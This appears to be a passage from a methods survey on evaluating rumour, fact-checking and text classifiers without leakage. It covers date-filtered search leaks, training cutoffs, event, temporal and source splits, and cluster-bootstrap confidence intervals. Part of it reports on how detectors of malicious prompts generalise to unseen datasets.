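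On QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers, using all the evidence instead of only what passed the date filter raised accuracy by just 0.05 points. The filter had kept 91% of the evidence. The size of this leak thus depends mainly on how the collectors gathered their evidence.

Systems that search the live web are harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

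Some pages had been updated since publication, such as a 2017 missile database that listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with links to newer headlines beside them, and some pages had wrong dates. Sometimes the answer could be inferred from an omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that none had started by 2024.

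El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions whose answers had appeared in Google results, a language model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that had the worst leaks. The model did no better with clean pages than with no pages, so its apparent skill came entirely from later information.

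Even a page with the right date can leak later information through its position in the search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic, appeared prominently in the results. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of the web from the relevant date, but a present-day search engine that ranks those copies could still show this bias.

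How much performance a system loses when researchers enforce the dates depends on the task. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system that checks when each statement in its reasoning became public and bases its final answer only on statements that pass. They compared it with a model that is only told to respect the date and one that uses date-filtered search. Higher scores are better, but the three tasks use different scales, so only scores within a row are comparable.

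| Task | Instruction only | Date-filtered search | Search with every statement checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares in the first half of 2020 | 0.704 | 0.724 | 0.613 |
| Basketball players' salaries | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.695 |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.818 |

In the share task, the model was supposed to know nothing about events after 1 December 2019, before the pandemic. Measured against the average score of 0.5 for a random ranking, the check removed almost half of the apparent skill. The check made almost no difference for court rulings, probably because precedents and arguments are public before the decision. Judging whether a rumour about a shooting is true seems closer to the share task, because the deciding facts usually come out later.

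### Testing only on events after the cutoff

The most direct way to rule out remembered outcomes is to test on events after the training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues used 1,942 forecasting questions whose answers became known before all three of their models' cutoffs and 827 whose answers became known after them. They estimated what share of the reasoning behind each forecast relied on later information, giving more weight to statements that influenced the forecast more. For Qwen3.5 without search, the share fell from 5.2% on the earlier questions to 0.6% on the later ones. With date-filtered search, it was 13.1% on the earlier questions and 16.7% on the later ones, so using recent questions nearly eliminated leaks from memory but did not reduce leaks from search.

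It can be hard to tell when a model's training text ends. Paleka and colleagues describe the published cutoff as a guideline rather than a guarantee, since a company may update the model with newer text after pretraining. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 did not identify any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this answer could have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

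Comparing several models shortens the usable period further. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on biomedical research, lists eight models with stated cutoffs from September 2025 to June 2026. For all of them, it uses only studies that first became public after June 2026. It excluded 95 candidate studies after finding that they had come out earlier as preprints. Researchers who test on social media posts should likewise look for earlier versions of the same rumour. *BioStudyBench* rejects the simpler option of telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, citing evidence that models use the knowledge anyway.

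Researchers can also question the model about each event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this with supposedly recent events and excluded 12 that the model already had reliable knowledge of. The model then judged 800 invented false claims about the eight remaining events. For four of these events, it reported having no basis for judging 55–63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the figure was only 17%, because the model could recognise many of the claims from older conspiracy theories about the forum. This check relies on the model's own account of its knowledge, which may be wrong.

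New claims about old facts are common. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had assessed in the last three months of 2025. They asked six language models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared it with the evidence in the published fact-check. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially contaminated, meaning the model could supply much of the evidence from memory. One such claim was about a law from 1986, and another, published in December 2025, was about an English town that had cancelled its fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus.

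When the models could also search the web, all six did better on the claims they could partly check from memory than on the rest. The largest difference was 11.3 points of macro-F1, for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had the highest score on those claims but not on the others. He and colleagues call this inflation, but these claims may simply be easier. They are also a minority, so they raise a model's accuracy on the whole collection by at most about 3 points. A newsroom will also receive claims about old laws and walruses, and a model that can reject them from memory is useful to it. Excluding such claims makes sense when testing whether a system can find new evidence, but not when estimating its accuracy on next month's claims.

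### Small test sets that soon go out of date

Strict criteria for ruling out contamination leave few test examples. Only 154 of the 901 claims were free of potential contamination for all six models by every measure that He and colleagues used. At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for 154 claims is about 8 percentage points either way, and the models' accuracies ranged only from 49% to 64%.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the Middle East conflict of 2026, which began after their models' training cutoffs. They gave the models the news available at 11 moments and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error could be as large as 15 percentage points. The results are also weak evidence of how the models would do on another conflict, because all the questions concern this one. Li and colleagues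 present the work as a case study of how models reason about an unfolding crisis, not as a forecasting benchmark.

A test set of recent events also becomes outdated as newer models are trained. The *LiveFact* claims concern 737 news events from November 2025, after the August 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.2, one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested. Six of the eight models in *BioStudyBench* have cutoffs after November 2025, so their training data may cover the same events. Xu and colleagues designed *LiveFact* to be renewed monthly, but people have to check the new claims, which limits how many they can release.

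Much of that work goes into labels that depend on the date. *LiveFact* supplies the evidence available three days before each event, on the day, and three days after. A claim is labelled "ambiguous" until the evidence can settle it. Of the 4,392 claims, 3,698 are ambiguous three days before the event but only 1,598 on the day. A test that used the final labels throughout would penalise a model for correctly labelling a claim "ambiguous" at an earlier date.

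Renewing a test set is useful even if no model has seen the old one. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 models on 12 collections of dated texts and tried to predict each model's score for the following year. The average error was about a third lower when they used only the latest year's score than when they averaged the scores from all earlier years. Test texts become less representative of new texts as they age, so a newsroom with limited labelling time should spend some of it on recent posts every year.

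### Models trained up to a fixed date

A researcher can use a model whose training text ends before the test events, instead of choosing later events. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models of the same design, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They had the models label 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price.

When each headline was rated by a model trained only on earlier text, headlines rated one standard deviation more favourable were followed by next-day returns 0.28 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.33 percentage points when the newest model rated all the headlines, so most of the predictive value remained without hindsight. A difference in general ability may also explain part of the gap, since the newest model did slightly better on ordinary language tests.

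Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor and has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Yan and colleagues also had to create new examples for each year to teach the models to follow instructions, because existing examples could contain later knowledge. They used a recent language model to write questions and answers about documents from each year, and restricted it to words from the document plus a fixed list of function words. This keeps out new facts, although the recent model's later knowledge could still affect which old facts the questions cover.

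Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to avoid retraining. Their method finds a prompt that brings out what a model has memorized about past share prices, then reduces the influence of that memory on the prediction. In the most affected of five models, it lowered the average simulated return on past data by 67%. For the three larger models, it left returns in 2025 almost unchanged, as expected if it mainly suppresses memory. But the model still contains the outcomes, and a researcher cannot be sure that the method has suppressed all of them.

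A model with a fixed training cutoff gives firmer assurance that it has not read about the test events, and it makes older collections usable again. The 2013 version of DatedGPT predates all five of PHEME's large events, so a researcher could fine-tune it on the first four and test it on the Germanwings crash without any risk that it had read about the crash in pretraining. It is also more than ten times the size of the BERT model in the rumour experiments, so its limited size is only a minor drawback for this kind of classifier. A newsroom that plans to use a much larger current model would still have to test that model on recent events.

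## How well a held-out split predicts performance on new data

Temporal and event-wise splits usually give lower scores than random splits, but they can also be harder than real use, so the lower score is not always the more accurate prediction. To find out which split predicts best, researchers have to compare each split's score with performance on separately collected data.

### Seven tasks and seven new samples

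Søgaard and colleagues made this comparison for seven language tasks. They estimated performance from the original corpus in three ways:

- **Random split:** they chose the test texts by chance.
- **Length-based split:** they tested on the longest tenth of the sentences, so every test sentence was longer than any in training.
- **Adversarial split:** they picked a text at random and used the texts most similar to it as the test set, which leaves few similar texts to train on. They did this five times and averaged the results.

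They then tested on a new sample of text that a user would expect the system to handle. For example, a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* tagged articles from the Xinhua news agency. For headlines, emoji and news categories, the new sample was the most recent part of the data. In those three tasks, a temporal split therefore gives the result that the other splits are meant to predict.

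Because guessing is easier on some test sets than on others, they reported most results as error reductions,

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b),

where p_s is the system's score and p_b is the score from random guessing. A system that is 90% accurate where guessing gives 50% has removed four-fifths of the errors, so r = 0.8. At 95% where guessing gives 90%, r is only 0.5. A negative value means that the system does worse than guessing.

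| Task | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which listed word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Whether two words have swapped places | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing (compared with copying the sentence) | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (size of error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
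| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News categories | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on new data for all seven tasks. Even the adversarial split overestimated it for four: tagging, swapped words, translation quality and news categories. It underestimated performance on the other three, including the emoji task, where the classifier did worse than guessing on the adversarial split but better than guessing on the new tweets.

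Søgaard and colleagues calculated the average squared difference between each split's results and those on the new samples. It was 0.030 for the random split, 0.015 for the length-based split and 0.011 for the adversarial split.

The averages overstate the case for adversarial splits. About 96% of the improvement from random to adversarial splits comes from the two tasks about words in sentences, where the random split was furthest off. On the other five tasks, the average error was 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for length-based splits and 0.004 for adversarial splits. The length-based split predicted performance poorly for emoji and news, where longer texts were easier to classify. The random split was closer than the adversarial split on two of the three tasks that used later texts as the new sample.

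A deliberately difficult split is useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses, but its score can overestimate or underestimate performance on new data. The score is a good predictor only if the test set differs from the training set in much the same way as the new data will. This is the main argument for splitting by date or event, since a rumour classifier will be used on later posts and new events.

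### When the split changes the winner

A random split can inflate some systems' scores more than others, which can mislead researchers choosing between them. Søgaard and colleagues tested their tagger with and without its final layer, which chooses the tags for a whole sentence together instead of one word at a time. Adding the layer raised the score from 0.952 to 0.962 under the random split but lowered it from 0.930 to 0.927 on the new Xinhua articles. The drop is small and comes from a single sample, whose annotators may have followed different habits, so it is weak evidence for removing the layer. But a researcher who relied on the random split would have expected a clear benefit that did not appear on the new articles.

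In a larger example, Gupta (*Spend Classification Without Leakage*, 2026) trained classifiers to assign product codes to short descriptions of items that US state governments bought. Governments buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test descriptions also appear in the training data. The table gives accuracy on Washington State's purchases from Amazon. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the code of the most similar training description, much like the crude classifier for the twelve invented posts. DistilBERT is a fine-tuned language model.

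| Split | Nearest neighbour | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| No description in both training and test | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Later periods | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| Unseen suppliers | 83.5% | 85.8% |

The language model is 2 to 4 points better under three of the splits, but a buyer who saw only the random split would conclude that it isn't worth its cost. The nearest-neighbour classifier gains most from the random split because it can often find an exact copy of the test description. On California's records, naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier, came first under all four splits, so the best classifier changed with the split in only one of the two collections. Gupta trained DistilBERT only once per split, and a second run might shift these margins.

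The ranking of classifiers changed more in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*. The random forest on MiniLM's output had the highest score under random splits, but on later articles it scored about half as much as logistic regression on FinBERT's output. Masking names in crisis tweets similarly had opposite effects on scores for familiar and new events. Choosing a classifier by its random-split score can thus mean choosing the one that benefits most from repetition.

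### A check against live use

Gupta also compared benchmark scores with the decisions of people using a commercial product. The product first looks for earlier purchases that the customer has already coded and uses a classifier only for the rest. In one month, reviewers accepted 351 of 1,084 classifier suggestions unchanged (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%).

The closest benchmark figures come from California's records, which have similarly terse descriptions. On test descriptions that did not appear in training, naive Bayes was 31.9% accurate and a nearest-neighbour classifier using sentence embeddings was 34.8% accurate. Naive Bayes scored 45.9% on the whole random test set. It scored 40.8% under the split that kept every copy of a description on the same side, which was also about 8 points above the acceptance rate.

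Performance differed between two test sets made up entirely of unseen descriptions, probably because the sets contained different items. Holding out every copy of a description can put common purchases in the test set. In a random split, a common purchase nearly always has a copy in the training data, so the unseen descriptions left in the test set are mostly of rare items. The product's classifier also receives mostly items that nobody has coded before. Predicting its performance required a test set with the right mix of common and rare cases as well as no overlap with the training data.

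This evidence is encouraging but limited. Gupta founded the company that sells the product, and no outsider checked the figures. Each customer uses its own list of categories, so the live task differs from the benchmark. A prediction based on Washington's records, which have long product titles, would have been 69% to 77%. The three customers' acceptance rates also varied by about nine points, so the narrow interval around the pooled rate is a poor guide to the rate for a fourth customer.

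### Holding out a whole source

Some collections have no useful dates or events but combine data from several sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used such a collection to test classifiers that flag malicious prompts sent to language models. The collection had 18 datasets, but Fomin merged two that were very similar, which left 17 sources. In each round, Fomin trained the classifiers on 16 sources and tested them on the remaining one.

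Fomin's main measure was how well the classifiers ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones, given as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources, and 0.912 on unseen sources. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four language models on which the classifiers were built. Some of the sources came with official test sets, but testing on these didn't reveal the drop. The AUC on them was 0.997, because each contained examples from the same source as part of the training data.

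Eleven of the 17 sources contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. In training, anything that identifies one of these sources also reveals the label, just as "walker" did in Twitter15. Such cues were plentiful, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with up to 96.6% accuracy. But they don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five sources with a reasonable mix of labels.

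AUC can't be computed for a source whose prompts all have the same label, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds. Each round has its own classifier, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Part of the fall in AUC could come from combining these different scales. Accuracy per source, which avoids this problem, ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

Holding out a source, like holding out an event, keeps a whole group of related texts out of training, so the classifier can't benefit from recognising the group. Both also leave relatively few groups to test on. But a new event usually brings new names and claims while the platform, collection method and labelling rules stay the same. A new source can change all of these at once, as well as what the label means.

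Splitting by event and splitting by source cannot replace each other. In Twitter16, the posts from one source were all true, so a classifier could still use the source as a shortcut after the events were separated. If two collections of rumours both cover the crash of flight MH17, holding out one collection still leaves the crash in training. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another source, and all of these prompts were harmless.

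A held-out source can also be too easy or too hard a test. Fomin notes that the score will overstate performance in real use if the sources were built in similar ways, and could be too high or too low if they don't resemble real traffic. Holding out every source of the same category at once lowered accuracy by only another 2.6 points overall. But in a category with two sources, which resembled each other, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

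The number and variety of training sources probably matter too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained similar classifiers on one harmless and one malicious source at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on those sources but fell by 4 to 99 points on unseen ones, although the range in the paper's summary is 15 to 99. A classifier trained on only one source of each kind has little chance to learn which differences between them matter.

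### Nine events are nine observations

A score on unseen events is an estimate whose precision depends mainly on the number of events. Suppose a researcher tests a classifier with leave-one-event-out cross-validation on nine events with 100 posts each. The classifier labels 80% of posts correctly on six events and 50% on the other three, or 70% overall. If the researcher treats the 900 posts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 67% to 73%.

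That interval describes further posts about the same nine events. To estimate performance on a new event, the researcher should resample events, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw nine events at random from the nine, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the posts about the drawn events, with the labels the classifier originally gave them, and compute the accuracy. A draw with four of the easier events and five of the harder ones gives 63%.
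3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

In this example, the interval runs from 60% to 80%. Labelling 1,000 posts per event, with the same accuracy on each event, would narrow the first interval to 69–71% but leave the second unchanged.

With so few events, the bootstrap interval tends to be slightly too narrow. A simple alternative is

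mean ± t · s / √m,

where m is the number of events, s is the standard deviation of their scores and t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it gives 70 ± 2.31 × 15 / 3, or about 58% to 82%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals in simulations of texts grouped by author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, resampling authors produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling authors and then the texts within each author raised this to 94.7%. Both versions added an imaginary author with one correctly and one incorrectly classified text, which prevents misleadingly narrow intervals when the classifier is nearly always right. With about three texts per author, the two-stage method gave wider intervals than necessary.

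How much the grouping matters depends on how alike the results are within a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale. If the classifier gets either every post about an event right or every one wrong, the event counts as a single observation. If its mistakes are unrelated to the event, every post counts separately. Anglin gives an approximation for the cases in between:

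effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)),

where n is the number of texts, B is the average number per group and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between groups. The five largest PHEME events have 1,972 rumours, or about 394 each. If ρ were 0.1, these would be worth only 49 independent rumours. Anglin's further correction for having few groups halves this to about 24. At 47% accuracy, the margin of error would then be about 20 points, close to the 17 calculated earlier from the five separate scores.

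Treating prompts as independent can also understate the uncertainty about performance on new sources. Fomin reports an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC, which treats 105,034 prompts as independent. The average accuracy over the 17 sources is 80.6%, and their spread implies a margin of about 8 points if they are a fair sample of future sources, compared with 0.2 points if the prompts are treated as independent.

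Resampling cannot make up for a very small number of groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard formulas can fail on small test sets even after an adjustment for grouping. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals by resampling five datasets and warns that their narrowness is not evidence of a large effective sample. Five groups may resemble each other by chance. Leave-one-event-out adds another complication because any two of its nine classifiers share seven of their eight training events. Resampling their predictions without retraining them does not show how the results would change with different training events.

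Having only a few test events also makes it hard to tell which of two classifiers is better. *PHEMEPlus* (2022) added outside evidence to the rumours about PHEME's five largest events. Combining the rumour with the evidence worked best on four of the five events for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the exception was the Germanwings crash for BERT and the Ottawa shooting for RoBERTa. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on at least four of five events 37.5% of the time. One of them would win on all five 6.25% of the time, which is still above the usual 5% significance threshold. With nine events, eight wins are enough for a significant result.

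### Resampling by week

A temporal test set may contain no clear events, but texts from the same week still tend to share news and labels, so researchers can resample weeks instead of events. For their classifier of merger news, Xue and colleagues grouped the test articles by calendar week, drew weeks with replacement until they had as many as the test period contained, and recalculated the score from the original predictions. They repeated this 1,000 times.

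| Test period | Articles | Weeks | MCC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 786 | 11 | 0.138 | 0.066 to 0.205 |
| March–August 2025 | 1,275 | 25 | 0.133 | 0.040 to 0.220 |

The longer period has more articles and more weeks, but its interval is wider because the classifier's scores varied more from month to month. It scored −0.067 in March and 0.295 in May, while its scores in June, July and August were all close to 0.12. The three-month interval could not reflect bad months like March, because the test set contained no such month and resampling draws only from the weeks in the test set. The longer test also has a flaw, since it includes April and May, the months Xue and colleagues used to choose the classifier's settings.

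The blocks should be at least as long as the stories in the data. If people discuss a disaster for a month, using weekly blocks means treating four batches of posts about it as unrelated, which makes the interval too narrow. Monthly blocks would fix this but leave a three-month test with only three observations. Showing the three monthly scores is then more informative than calculating an interval from them.

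### Matching the split to the intended use

Anglin suggests asking whether anyone will use the classifier on texts from outside the collection the labelled sample came from. If not, it helps for the classifier to learn the habits of particular authors, and a split by author may be unnecessary. If so, the researcher has to decide what will be new about those texts. The table extends this reasoning to the splits described so far.

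| Intended use | Suitable split | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the rest of a closed archive | random | a text |
| Later posts about a disaster already under way | by date within each disaster | a disaster |
| All posts next month, about old and new events | temporal | a week or month |
| The next event of a familiar type | event-wise, testing only on later events | an event |
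| An unfamiliar type of event | hold out every event of one type | a type of event |
| Posts from a new platform or collection | hold out a source | a source |

No single type of split always gives the lowest score. On California's purchase records, naive Bayes scored 41.0% on later periods and 33.7% on unseen suppliers. On Washington's, the scores were almost equal, at 78.5% and 77.8%. A company that wants to know how the classifier will handle a new customer's suppliers needs the score on unseen suppliers, whether or not it is the lower one.

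In real use, a classifier often receives a mix of repeated and new items. Researchers can estimate its accuracy on that mix by scoring each kind separately and weighting the scores by their expected shares. In Gupta's random split of California's records, naive Bayes was 56.0% accurate on descriptions it had trained on and 31.9% accurate on the others. Its overall accuracy was 45.9% because 58% of the test set were repeats. If only 20% of a new customer's records were repeats, the expected accuracy would be 0.2 × 56.0% + 0.8 × 31.9% = 36.7%. This assumes that repeated and new items are about as difficult as before. A newsroom could do the same calculation for posts about old and new events.

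The time gap between training and test data should also match the gap expected in use. Søgaard and colleagues trained three headline generators on similar amounts of news and tested them all on articles from 2004. They scored the output by its overlap in word pairs with the real headlines. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. The generator trained on 1999–2003 scored 0.208 and the one trained on 1994–1998 scored 0.161, so training on the older data roughly halved the improvement over copying. One cause was that "US" had been replacing "U.S." in headlines. The generator trained on a random half of the data from all ten years scored 0.205, nearly as high as the one trained on 1999–2003. A publisher that retrains every year would learn little from a test with a five-year gap.

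### What to report

A reader needs enough information to judge whether the test resembles the intended use. For the classifier tested on nine events, a short report might look like this, with invented figures for the random split, overlap and dates:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Random split | 85% |
| Event-wise split, average over events | 70% |
| Drop | 15 points |
| Spread over events | 80% on six events, 50% on three; 95% interval 58–82% |
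| Overlap | 4% of test posts have a near-duplicate in training; vocabulary intersection-over-union 0.12 |
| Dates | posts from March 2023 to May 2025; pretrained model's training cutoff December 2022 |

Both scores should use the same metric and come from training sets of the same size. The drop between them should be reported in points rather than as an audit ratio. Each event's score should appear with the event's number of posts and mix of labels, because a score of 50% means something different on a balanced event than on one where nine posts in ten are false.

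Conflicting labels are also worth reporting if the dataset has many, because they limit the accuracy a classifier can reach. Gupta found that 47.6% of California's purchase records had a description that also appeared with a different code. A classifier that reads only the description must give all copies the same code, so it does best by choosing the most common one. That limits accuracy to 79.4% on California's records, compared with 98.4% on Washington's. A score of 75% would therefore be close to the maximum for California but far below it for Washington.

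Papers should report the dates of the training, development and test sets separately and, if fact-checkers added the labels later, how much later.
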